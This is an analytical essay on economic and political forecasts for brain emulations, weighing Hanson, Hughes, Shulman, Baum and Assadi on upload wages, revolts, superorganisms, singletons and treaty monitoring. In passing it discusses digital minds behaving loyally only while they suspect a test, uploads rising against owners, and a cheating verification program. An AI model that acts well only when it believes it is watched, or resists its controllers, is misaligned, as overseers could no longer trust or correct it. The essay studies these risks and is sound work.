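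Uploads would need protection too. Thieves who stole one copy could run millions of slaves from it in hidden places, so Hanson expects uploads to rely on police, cryptography, and perhaps skulls rigged to self-destruct. A 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), describes four legal positions uploads might have: illegal residents, slaves, free tenants whom a landlord could evict from their computers, or free debtors whose lenders could repossess them. Hanson prefers free uploads who rent or borrow, but adds that his forecasts hardly depend on which position is most common. The competition he describes could therefore happen under decent or terrible laws, and the case for accepting uploads is much better under decent ones.

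### Taxes, delay and segregation

If voters demand action, Hanson would have politicians tax uploads and copying and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. Wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He admits that politicians often miss such bargains, partly because the losers are hard to identify. He also notes that, counted per copy, the policy would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

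Taxing uploads to support humans is harder than it looks. Hanson later suggested, as a round figure, that an upload might earn $1 a year. If a human needs $1,000 a year to live, supporting one human would take a tenth of the income of 10,000 uploads, but uploads living at subsistence could not spare a tenth. The tax would have to either reduce the number of copies until the remaining ones earned enough to pay it, or fall on the owners of the computers and the land beneath them. A tax on owners would restrict copying less and would also avoid the charge of robbing the poor.

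Hanson argues against delay because computers would keep improving while politicians held up uploading. When the ban ended, the first uploads would run faster and cost less to copy, so billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job before anyone else had a chance. The change would also be more sudden, with a greater risk of war or unrest. He would therefore speed up the research. His argument is good against a delay that only lets hardware accumulate, but weaker against one that governments use to spread ownership or write the laws he himself says are needed. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute sees a case for holding back the underlying research until people know whether uploading is a good idea, though he grants that neuroscience and brain imaging have other valuable uses.

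Hanson opposes segregating uploads from humans because he thinks mixing keeps the peace. He argues that short people could in theory band together and kill all the tall people, but don't, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. He thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He would therefore let uploads live among humans and use the same banks and markets, and he warns against driving them into space, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about taxes limits his own fallback of a levy to support unemployed humans, because a levy large enough to support billions of people might provoke a revolt.

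### What *The Age of Em* adds

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017) describes the book's core method as applying current social science to a world whose economy uploads have taken over. The book is detailed enough to cover the size of the uploads' cities and the music they might listen to. According to Baum in Scientific American, some biological humans in the book live at the margins on income from upload companies, and the rest die out. In 1994 Hanson had written that almost everyone could gain. The two statements are consistent, since the 1994 statement describes what good institutions would make possible and the book describes what happens to people who own nothing, but the book's picture is much bleaker.

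In the book, Hanson also tells readers to expect strange descendants, whose habits and attitudes may differ from ours as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. The economist Bryan Caplan replies on Econlib (2016) that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed. He also objects to calling uploads our descendants, because he reserves the word for biological humans and thinks Hanson has presented a philosophical position as a forecast.

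Hanson had made a similar argument about values in 2008. Farming seemed immoral to hunters, and industrial life seemed immoral to farmers, yet the groups that adopted the new way "won so big" that they converted or displaced the others. This is plausible as a forecast but fails as a defence of the new values, since Bostrom's unconscious companies would also win.

Some readers doubt that anyone can forecast in such detail. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) finds that nearly all the successful predictions Hanson cites as precedents looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and were mostly estimates of simple quantities. The one comparable effort was a 1900 article by John Watkins, and the reviewer judges only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. This record weakens Hanson's predictions about cities and music more than his prediction that wages will fall, which follows from a few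 assumptions. Whether courts would go on enforcing humans' property rights is one of the more complicated predictions.

### Hughes's democratic alternative

Hanson and Hughes's 2006 debate began as a quarrel about what the 1994 essay had said. In *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes had compared its "dismal, elitist utopia" to Marx's prediction of universal poverty, set in the Matrix. Hanson answered that he had been forecasting this future, not celebrating it. Economists normally begin with a lightly regulated case because it is easiest to analyse, and then work out what various policies would change. Hughes was only partly persuaded. He thought the essay had left democratic choice out of its possible futures, and that people who heard only about stock ownership would demand a ban.

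Hughes instead wanted an ordinary welfare state, extended to new kinds of citizen. He proposed a basic income, limits on copying and, if the economy began doubling every couple of weeks, strong regulation to slow it down. Laws could cap the working week at 50 hours, forbid drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and reserve at least 30 per cent of every upload's processing time for its own unpaid pursuits. He suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, to stop one prolific family from outvoting everybody. He admitted that the problem of copies and citizenship troubled him greatly, and he took this as another reason for caution.

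In reply, Hanson repeatedly asked Hughes who the poor were. Each copy in a large family would have a tiny income, but the family as a whole might be very rich. Humans would have far larger incomes than uploads, yet many would be closer to subsistence. Hanson also suggested that the worst off might be the uploads that regulation prevented from existing. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", whatever the numbers. That principle is reasonable, but a tax office would still have to decide whether to count a million copies as one taxpayer.

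The more damaging reply was that a minimum wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload and the legal minimum wage is $100. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. If he hires them legally, he pays $1 million a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of his copies will report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running uploads efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product must have taken. Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise upload wages to more than ten times the unregulated level, which would be $10 a year in this example.

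Hanson pointed out that to regulate wages, regulators would have to eliminate "free wage zones" abroad, "so global governance would be required", and Hughes replied, "Here we agree." Hanson took this as a reason to doubt that wage regulation would work, while Hughes took it as a reason to build a global authority. Hughes ended the debate by recommending Bostrom's essay on the singleton as a better model than Hanson's, though he thought few people would be enthusiastic about living under a despot or a superintelligent machine.

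However, although regulating the wages of uploads requires global governance, some of what Hughes wanted does not. A state could fund a basic income for humans by taxing land, which cannot move abroad. It would not need to inspect every computer room, and copies could go on multiplying elsewhere. If the aim is only to keep existing people alive and comfortable, much of Hughes's programme would not require a singleton.

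The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, proposed a remedy based on the design of the uploads' environment. Plankton produce vast numbers of young, most of which die, while mammals in complex environments raise a few with care. A digital world that was complex and dangerous enough might likewise reward uploads who invested heavily in a few offspring. The idea is attractive, but someone would have to stop rivals from offering a simpler world that favored uploads who had many offspring and invested little in each.

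### Whether evicted uploads would go quietly

All of this assumes that uploads would obey the law even when obeying meant death. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, a 2008 post reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman imagines a Google server farm that runs millions of copies of a programmer named Alice. Each earns just enough to pay for her hardware. A new programming language then makes Bob, a cheaper worker, just as useful. If an Alice produces 1.00 a day and a Bob 1.05, the Bobs can bid the hardware rent up to 1.05, leaving every Alice 0.05 short on the same day. Since a copy without hardware stops running, millions of closely related people would face death because of a 5 per cent difference in output.

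Shulman doubts that the Alices would comply. They could use politics or violence to get capital from its owners, and they could seek allies among the many other uploads who expected the same fate. Their power to do this depends more on numbers, skill and access to weapons than on legal title. He concludes that owners would lose their property unless they could reliably make uploads sacrifice themselves. But if that were possible, somebody could also run an obedient population that set up a global singleton. On this argument, Hanson's peaceful market needs a degree of control that would make the market unnecessary.

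Hanson replied the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He argued that people with ordinary personalities, living in poor cultures, have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of the unproductive elderly, mostly without totalitarian government. Uploads might demand some guarantee before they took out a loan on a body, perhaps an endless retirement in a cheap, slow virtual reality. He expected cultures that could avoid giving such guarantees to have a substantial advantage, and he listed ways to prevent revolts:

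- Lenders could fit bodies with devices, like those that track stolen cars, to find and disable them.
- Owners could introduce better versions gradually, and keep copies that would become obsolete together on hardware in different places.
- A family could train its copies in several trades, so that no single change wiped it out.
- Employers could choose uploads who had never revolted, even in simulated revolts designed to tempt them.
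- Other copies of the same mind could own the hardware and switch it off themselves.

Hanson's historical argument is his weakest. A culture can accept slavery without persuading its slaves to accept it, and in 1994 Hanson himself cited slave rebellions as evidence that segregated classes rise up. Gradual replacement and varied training are more convincing, because with them there is no moment when every Alice has the same grievance. His earlier account of selection also supports his case, since he expected evolution to favour uploads who regard the end of one copy as no worse than forgetting a party, as long as another copy carries on.

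Retirement could be cheaper than Hanson allowed. If running costs fall in proportion to speed, an upload that costs $1 a year at full speed would cost a tenth of a cent a year at one thousandth of that speed. One cent invested at 10 per cent interest would pay for this indefinitely. The retired upload would experience only about nine hours in each calendar year and would depend on other people to maintain the machine. But an employer who saved one cent by refusing to pay would gain little over a competitor who paid. A law against deleting unemployed uploads might therefore survive competition even though a high minimum wage would not.

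Shulman answered that Hanson's methods could work, but that they were the "powerful methods of control" he had in mind. Hanson thought this absurd, because lenders repossess cars and employers check work histories today, and neither practice leads to a totalitarian world regime. Both seem partly right. It takes less control to keep scattered tenants from rebelling than to make a whole population conquer the world on command. But testing thousands of copies of a mind in simulated revolts is very different from checking a reference, and an army could use the same test to choose its soldiers.

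### Whether humans would keep their property

Uploads could keep the peace among themselves and still take what humans own. In Scientific American, Baum thinks it too optimistic to expect that humans could live on investments, because very intelligent uploads "should figure out a way to take all the income". He says biological humans would then go extinct unless the uploads chose to pay some kind of welfare. He doesn't describe how uploads would take the income, but Shulman suggests two ways in his comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

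One danger is force. A ruling group usually has selfish reasons not to destroy the people under it, since it can trade with them or tax them. Those reasons disappear once the people's labour is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. Shulman adds that most genocides of the past hundred years have involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. That is too sweeping, since Guatemala's Maya and Europe's Roma, who were also victims of genocide, were mostly poor. But a rich and idle minority with no military value would clearly be in danger.

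The other way is legal. If one human has an income of $1,000, 1,000 uploads have $1 each, and the total is divided equally, everyone gets about $2. The uploads' income doubles and the human starves. A legislature in which each copy had a vote might easily pass such a measure. Hughes's general principle of taking from the rich and giving to the poor would produce this result if applied strictly per head, though he clearly didn't intend it.

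Hanson asked whether his critics seriously could not imagine great inequality without the many poor exterminating the few rich, and he also warned that people who expect a war help to bring one about. His comparison with short and tall people is a better defence. Uploads who owned property would have reason to fear any precedent for confiscation, because the next majority might confiscate theirs. But this protects humans only if many uploads own property. If humans held nearly all the capital and uploads lived on wages, as in the scenario where humans do best, few uploads would lose anything by allowing confiscation. Humans would probably be safer if they held a smaller share of the wealth and more uploads owned property.

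### Whether it would be a good outcome

Hanson and Hughes would still disagree even if every court enforced every contract. Hanson thinks it is good to create people whose lives will be worth living, and he is grateful that others created him. For him, the uploads that a high minimum wage would prevent from existing are therefore a reason against it, though not a decisive one. Hughes thinks that possible people have no rights, and that we should make whoever exists as happy as possible but have no duty to create anyone. He suggested that Hanson's view led to what philosophers call the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller and much happier one. Hanson said he had never found this conclusion repugnant.

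Accepting the conclusion does not quite commit anyone to unrestrained copying. Suppose there is an income of 1,000 to share, that a life is just barely worth living at an income of 1, and that welfare is the natural logarithm of income:

| Uploads | Income each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 46 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.69 | 347 |
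| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wanted the greatest total would choose 368 uploads over ten, but would stop well short of 1,000, where the extra lives add nothing. If competition drives incomes almost down to 1, it produces too many uploads even by the standard most favourable to large populations. A different formula would change the best number, but the problem would remain.

In his exchange with Shulman, Hanson used a different standard. He argued that if copying harms no third party, no deal could make everyone better off than the free market does, because possible people would rather have a short life than none. Reducing the population from nearly 1,000 to 368 would make the survivors richer but deprive the others of lives they would have wanted. Shulman objected that possible people cannot take part in present bargains. Hanson replied that anyone alive today who can save some capital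 would gain enormously from unrestrained growth. That is true, but it leaves out people who have nothing to save.

An upload earning a subsistence wage might still live comfortably, since it would have no body to feed and could live in virtual surroundings that cost almost nothing. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that wages near subsistence have been typical for most of human history, and that most animals live that way. This makes the prospect less strange, though many of those people went hungry and died young.

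None of this matters to someone who thinks uploads would feel nothing. Caplan took that view in another Econlib post (2016), and a reader asked him why a perfect substitute for a human mind would lack consciousness. Baum thinks uploads may well be conscious, but he sees the possibility that they would not be as a reason to avoid uploading, since a mistake could leave a world without conscious experience.

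If uploads are conscious, their happiness would depend a good deal on which workers lenders chose. People who truly enjoy hard work would find life worth living at a lower income, so a crowded world of them would be much happier than the table implies. If lenders instead chose people who merely do not refuse hard work, the table would be about right, though both kinds of upload would say they were glad to be alive.

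## The forecast that uploads would form a singleton themselves

Hanson's market needs contracts and police because most of its uploads would rather keep running than stop. In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman considers uploads who don't mind stopping. He argues that superorganisms of such uploads would outproduce everyone else and find it unusually easy to create a single world authority. He calls this a very brief sketch. If he is right, uploads may form a singleton themselves, whether or not any government has prepared for it.

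### What willing deletion makes possible

Running every short task on a fresh copy of an upload, saved at its best, would raise output once. Shulman expects more from experiments in training, because each round can build on the last. A company could put a million copies of one upload through different courses, test them all, use the best as the template for the next round and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. An upload that cared only about its own survival would be very unlikely to volunteer for a trial that only one copy in a million survives.

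Very large experiments would bring diminishing returns. If the copies' results follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 copies should score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Using a thousand times as many copies therefore increases the best copy's lead over the average by only about half. Repeating the experiment would help more, since a gain of 1 per cent in each round would double output after 70 rounds.

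How long one group could stay ahead depends on whether its discoveries work on other minds. Competitors could soon adopt a training method that suited everyone, but a method that relied on the quirks of one mind would be useless to them. Shulman thinks superorganisms would have a greater advantage if a larger share of methods were specific to one mind.

The group would also have to recover the cost of its experiments. If an improved upload copied itself as often as it could, it would drive its own wage down to subsistence and leave little for whoever had paid to improve it. Patents and copyright might help, but firms would be far more tempted to pirate workers than they are to pirate software today, because labour would make up much more of their costs. A superorganism could limit its own numbers without needing a court to stop its members from defecting. Hanson's families of copies would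 also have to restrict copying to keep prices up.

### Who would agree to it

Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He admits this is only indirect evidence. The survey question was about a successor, whereas a member of a superorganism would often have to accept deletion because a sibling copy would live on.

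Other people might think of deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

Even an upload that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to found such a group. Suppose A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both. If B and C are selfish, each may harm the other, which A would regret. So A does best to train itself before the split so that B and C will care about each other as much as about themselves.

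If copies are willing to be deleted, their values can also be kept fixed, because each copy can be replaced from a tested saved state before experience changes what it wants. Shulman's tests would include staged situations, psychological examinations and direct observation of the software.

### Why a small advantage could decide the outcome

A worker who produces slightly less than her rivals ordinarily earns slightly less, but at a subsistence wage she can no longer afford to rent her computer, as happens to Alice in Shulman's server farm example. Even a modest gain from these techniques would let a superorganism outbid other uploads for hardware, and Shulman expects superorganisms to become the overwhelming majority in an unregulated market. Uploads who owned their hardware and didn't depend on wages could remain less productive for as long as the law protected their property.

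A country could ban these practices, though Shulman thinks it might need upload police, perhaps themselves superorganisms, to enforce the ban. Foreign competition would be the bigger problem. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one allows superorganisms and doubles its output every two weeks while the other doubles every four. After 24 weeks, the first economy would be 64 times the size of the second. The second country might give up its ban before then, or the first might impose its values by influence or force. Like Bostrom, Shulman makes an exception for a singleton, which could control this kind of selection.

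The example assumes that better workers would keep raising the growth rate, which is doubtful. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the economy would double every few weeks, based partly on the time factories need to reproduce their own mass. If machinery limits growth, a country with superorganisms would gain a lead in output but might not grow much faster afterwards.

### A war that only one side could bear

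Shulman's most alarming example concerns two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever power strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. An individual in the attacking country would face a 90 per cent chance of death, which is a very strong reason not to start the war. For superorganisms, in Shulman's account, the loss would be no worse than the daily deletion and replacement they already undergo. They would use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with copies. Growing back from a tenth of the population takes about 3.3 doublings, or nearly seven weeks if the population doubles every two weeks and enough factories survive.

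The example depends heavily on there being only two powers. If a third power of equal size stayed out of the war, the attacker would finish with a tenth of its strength and face a rival ten times as large. Unless the attacker could hit every rival at once, it would have as much reason as an ordinary state to keep the peace. Shulman may also overstate the contrast between the two populations. Self-interested uploads could keep backups in distant bunkers, and those who regarded restoration from a backup as survival would fear the war less than he supposes.

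Two superorganisms facing each other would be in more danger than either power in the example. Neither would be much deterred by its own losses, and each would know that the other could wipe it out by striking first. This standoff could easily end in war, but it would also give both sides a very strong reason to want an enforceable treaty.

### Police and treaty monitors

Within one country, a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of a few tested minds. Shulman imagines as many as one such copy for every other resident. These copies could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying and uphold a liberal democratic constitution, but they could just as well maintain a permanent tyranny.

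Such close supervision would take half the country's hardware if each officer needed as much as the resident it watched. A country that still had to compete with others could hardly spare that much, so policing on that scale would be more practical after a singleton had formed than before.

Regular resets have another drawback, which Shulman does not discuss. An officer who returns to the same saved state every evening cannot remember yesterday's suspects. A criminal could try a different lie every day, and one that worked would probably work on every copy. The police could leave themselves notes, or make new saved states from officers with more experience, but someone would have to test each new state, and many small approved changes could add up to a large one. Older versions might help to catch such drift. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that brain emulation could preserve entire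 human minds to be consulted about later choices, so a government could ask the original officer what it thought of its successors.

The treaty between distrustful states uses the same techniques but does not require shared values. Suppose two states, each governed by copies of a different superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology. They set up monitoring teams with members from both superorganisms. An open-source program runs each team and protects its members from tampering, and the members jointly check the sensory information that reaches them. The teams observe and test everyone in both countries. Any member can raise an alarm without the others' permission, but all messages must be short and public so nobody can pass secrets in code. The members are regularly reset, so each state can admit them without giving its rival a list of targets.

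In his book, Hanson describes a smaller version of this device. Two uploads each put a short-lived copy into a "safe", one copy tells the other a secret, and only one bit of information leaves the safe. The upload that doesn't know the secret can then learn that it would agree if it did, without learning the secret itself.

The treaty would still be difficult to set up. Both sides could read an open-source program, but they would also have to trust the chips it ran on, which would be in buildings that one side controlled. Adding members would make the teams unwieldy. Hanson expects most wages in an upload economy to go to about 1,000 families of copies, which he calls "clans". If every clan wanted its own member on every team, each team would have 1,000 inspectors. Clans could share representatives, but they would already need to trust one another to some degree.

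Shulman thinks uploads would nevertheless have a good reason to try to form a singleton. Competition would push each group to alter its members' minds in ways that raised output but risked insanity or a change of values, because a group that refused might fall below subsistence. Shulman finds it plausible that uploads would try to create a singleton to prevent this, if they could do it before settlers spread too far into space. However, a group that expected to win the competition would have less reason to join, especially if it didn't mind its own values changing in the process.

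He concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form, which increases the risk of a singleton with bad values but reduces the risk of competition that no authority can restrain. He does not estimate which effect is larger.

### Hanson's reply on productivity

Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from loyalty, at much lower cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, and more efficient farmers have often displaced less efficient ones, without anyone being devoted to a superorganism. Uploads could manage this more easily than farmers, because a mind can agree before it is copied that the copy's life will end when the copy can no longer pay for it. This would select somewhat for uploads who accept such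 terms peacefully, but Hanson expects that selection to be much milder than the selection needed for complete loyalty. Superorganisms would need property rights in any case, to stop other groups from robbing or enslaving them. Once those rights existed, extending them to dealings among copies of the same mind would cost little.

This is a good answer to much of the productivity claim. A firm that wanted fresh workers every hour could hire anyone who would sign the contract, whatever they thought of the group. Hanson's later book accepts much of Shulman's account on this basis. In the book, most work is done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a working day and retire or end by its close. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Employers even want trainees to vary widely in ability, so that they can copy the best. Hanson and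 Shulman therefore disagree more about how much loyalty the work requires than about how uploads would work.

Hanson also objects that copying a single version would slow innovation. Copies sent to different jobs adapt differently, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that does best across all jobs may be worse at each job than the best specialist. Suppose a generalist scores 80 at each of three jobs, while each specialist scores 100 at a different job and 60 at the other two. The generalist has the higher average, 80 against about 73, but each job has a specialist who does it better.

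This is a serious problem for a superorganism that runs only one version of one mind. But Shulman's definition requires members to be related and willing to accept deletion, not identical. A superorganism could keep a separate saved state for each specialty, and Hanson himself expects uploads to be able to afford an archive copy for every five minutes of experience. It would then have to test thousands of different states for loyalty, while a uniform group would need to test only one. A superorganism therefore probably cannot have both specialised workers and uniform values that are easy to guarantee.

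Hanson suspects that extreme loyalty would have other drawbacks too. Evolution and culture have already adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might make them less mentally agile. Neither he nor Shulman has evidence about minds selected this strictly for loyalty. Even if Hanson is right, the loss of agility would matter more in research than in routine policing.

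### Hanson's reply on scale

The rest of Hanson's reply bears on whether superorganisms would become a singleton. He observes that successful systems often enforce shared values on a small scale but do so much less on larger ones. The parts of one animal's brain share values more closely than the members of its species do, and a firm is more united than a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He also doubts that anyone could separate a mind's values from the rest of it and install them in every copy as a small file. Even perfectly matched values would not guarantee good coordination, which depends on many other things.

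These comparisons are weakest where uploads differ most from anything in nature. No species can restore its members to an earlier state every evening, and such a reset removes a change in values even if nobody has noticed it. Other natural examples support Shulman. His Oxford talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010) compared software superorganisms to social insects and to the cells of a body. Worker ants and skin cells do sacrifice themselves for a larger whole, and evolution has produced such self-sacrifice many times. But ants still live in many rival colonies, and no single organism has taken over the Earth.

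Finally, Hanson argues that even if sharing values became more worthwhile than it is now, that would be a reason for groups to grow somewhat, not for one to include the whole world. He expects that workers in a given range of tasks will often be copies of one highly trained upload and will coordinate a little better as a result, but he sees no particular reason for such a group to keep expanding. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he adds that industrial economies had to weaken family clans, even though relatives cooperate well, because clans discouraged people from changing jobs or dealing fairly with outsiders. He thinks firms and cities would be wary of upload clans for the same reason and would avoid relying too much on any one of them.

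This is a strong objection to the idea that a superorganism would spread its values until it included everyone, but it does not address the idea that superorganisms with different values would bind themselves by treaty. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can contain many agents with conflicting goals, so a thousand clans under an enforceable agreement could form a singleton without becoming a single superorganism. Hanson does not discuss the monitoring teams in his reply, and he quotes the war example only to illustrate the gains from coordination. Contracts would not prevent that war, because no court would have authority over the two powers.

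Hanson's book gives some support to Shulman's view that uploading makes central power easier. Hanson thinks strong rulers would be more feasible among uploads because a ruler could run faster than everyone else, put short-lived copies in positions of trust and use safes to reassure suspicious citizens. But he also expects shifting coalitions of clans to compete for control of cities and firms, which is quite unlike a singleton. Shulman makes a good case that uploads could build a world authority more easily than humans could. It is much less certain that they would, because a treaty needs the consent of the strongest groups and conquest needs a war that leaves no strong bystander.

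### Choosing the first uploads

Bostrom's argument is a reason to want an authority before copying becomes cheap. Shulman's is a reason to think the authority would be easier to build once there were uploads to staff it. The danger is that competition might give the uploads inhuman values before they formed a singleton. Shulman therefore recommends shaping the earliest uploads through careful selection, testing and cultivation. If they were benevolent, the superorganisms and the singleton that grew from them would be more likely to preserve human values. On this view, choosing whom to scan first could matter more than creating a world government beforehand.

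The people making that choice might choose badly. Econlib points out that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interested humans would favour docile personalities and could enslave the uploads. A docile upload is convenient for its owner, but a million copies of it would make an obedient army for anyone who stole the file. An upload with firm principles would be harder to misuse, but also harder to correct if its principles turned out to be wrong. Loyalty tests cannot settle which kind to copy, because someone has to decide whom or what the uploads should be loyal to.

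Tests also could not fully reproduce the situation that matters most, in which an upload has a billion copies and controls the world's police. Hanson expects uploads in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation, and so to behave especially loyally. This would help keep them loyal as long as they could not tell a simulation from reality. But it would also make good behaviour in a test weak evidence of what they would do once they were sure that their power was real.

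Careful selection also takes time, and a group that spent a year testing candidates might lose to one that copied the first productive volunteer. Shulman's advice therefore still requires some agreement among the groups able to scan a brain, though it removes much of the need for a world government before uploading. If there were only a few such groups, their governments might manage this with a treaty limited to the first uploads. The treaty would have to last only until those uploads could help enforce a broader agreement.

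## Whether coordination short of a singleton would be enough

A treaty limited to the first uploads would leave the states that signed it independent. Assadi (2023) examines whether independent states could keep restraining competition. He focuses on what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand, though he does not assume that such a future would be bad.

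His historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Nobody chose this outcome, and without any means of global coordination nobody could have prevented it. His two examples of how something similar could happen again are competition among digital minds and the settlement of space.

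### Assadi's three stages

Assadi's model has three questions, taken in order. Is there a world government? If not, can states coordinate strongly enough to stop each other from doing things that bring an advantage but none of them wants? If not, is defence so much easier than attack that each state can ignore what the others do? A yes to any of these could in principle stop the competitive pressure. If all three answers are no, he thinks an evolutionary future would be unavoidable.

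In the model, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least *w* × *c* × *d*, where *w* is the probability that no world government forms, *c* the probability that strong coordination then fails too, and *d* the probability that defence then has no strong advantage. Guive Assadi put this lower bound at about one tenth in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, but didn't give a figure for each stage. Values of 80, 50 and 25 per cent would produce that bound, as would about 46 per cent for all three. If the three values were equal, each would have to be under about 21.5 per cent for the bound to fall below 1 per cent. Anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future therefore has to be fairly confident that several of these uncertain conditions won't hold, or very confident that one won't.

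The actual probability could be well above the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. But Assadi would reduce the figure to allow for the chance that humanity first dies out or loses control to artificial intelligence.

He is unsure about each stage taken separately. He does not think the historical trend towards larger states settles the first, since no state has ever ruled the whole world. He is more hopeful about promoting coordination between states, partly because it would also reduce the risk of war. He says he does not know whether future technology will favour attack or defence.

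Some hunter-gatherers, possibly including the Andaman islanders, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them by sea. A country that wanted to protect its uploads in the same way would need secure computers as well as secure borders. If a rival could steal copies of its best uploaded workers and run them elsewhere, the country might lose the advantage they gave it without being conquered.

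### Why agreements hold or fail

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey found a way to prevent overfishing without an outside authority. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved by one place every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The economist Elinor Ostrom used cases like this to show that the users of a shared resource can enforce rules on each other. Enforcement was easy in Alanya because a fisher who found someone else in his place knew immediately who had broken the rule and had good reason to object.

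The fishers of Alanya could see violations for themselves, but illegal copying of uploads would be much harder to notice. If a firm ran 10,000 unregistered uploads in a basement, its competitors might notice only that its prices were low. The parties to an agreement on uploads would have to pay inspectors to find violations.

Assadi also mentions the worldwide restrictions on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This example is encouraging, but scientists could measure the damage, and giving up CFCs cost countries far less than giving up cheap labour would. States might also disagree about what an agreement on uploads should protect. A ban on unconscious workers would be fairly easy to write if there were a test for consciousness and if minds lost consciousness in a single design step. But if each new design removed 0.1 per cent of what remained of the qualities people valued in a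 mind, half would be gone after about 700 changes, and no single change would seem serious enough to justify a diplomatic crisis.

Even states that want the same thing may fail to reach an agreement. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who explains why states go to war when a peaceful deal would leave both better off. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and cannot safely reveal it. The other is that neither side can commit itself to keeping the deal. Suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed territory. The added territory makes the first country stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

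States could deposit money with a neutral party and lose it if they broke the agreement, an idea Assadi takes from work on environmental treaties. A deposit worth a tenth of a country's yearly output would be a serious penalty today. But if the economy doubled every month, the same sum would be worth less than 0.003 per cent of yearly output after a year. To remain a deterrent, the deposit would have to consist of assets that grew with the economy, such as computer hardware. The neutral party would then control a large part of the world's hardware, so the states would have to trust it a great deal.

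Another proposal is for rivals to jointly build machines that automatically enforce their agreements. Assadi doubts that the rivals could trust the software, citing a 2015 programming contest. Contestants had to write a program that appeared to check whether an object was a nuclear weapon but secretly approved fakes, so that a state could pretend to dismantle weapons it was keeping. The code had to look innocent to expert judges. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed the test.

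Some writers expect advanced artificial intelligences to avoid these problems by reading each other's code. Assadi doubts this, because the code of a large neural network may be no easier to understand than a brain. Uploads would be at least as hard to read, since engineers could make them without understanding the brain. Shulman's monitoring teams partly avoid this difficulty by testing and watching uploads.

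Growing wealth might make agreements easier. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, argues that richer people have less to gain from a fight and more to lose. Suppose one of two equally wealthy people considers attacking the other, with a 60 per cent chance of taking everything and a 40 per cent chance of dying. If wealth *w* is measured in multiples of subsistence, welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth, and death counts as zero, the attack is worthwhile when 0.6 ln(2*w*) is greater than ln *w*. This is true only when *w* is below about 2.8, so a much richer person would not attack. Uploads at subsistence would be below the threshold, so the argument is not very reassuring about them unless those who make the decisions are much richer than the workers.

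### How much policing uploads would need

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) suggests that at some level of technology civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless it had first left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. They also cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary enough that some would cause great harm if they could.

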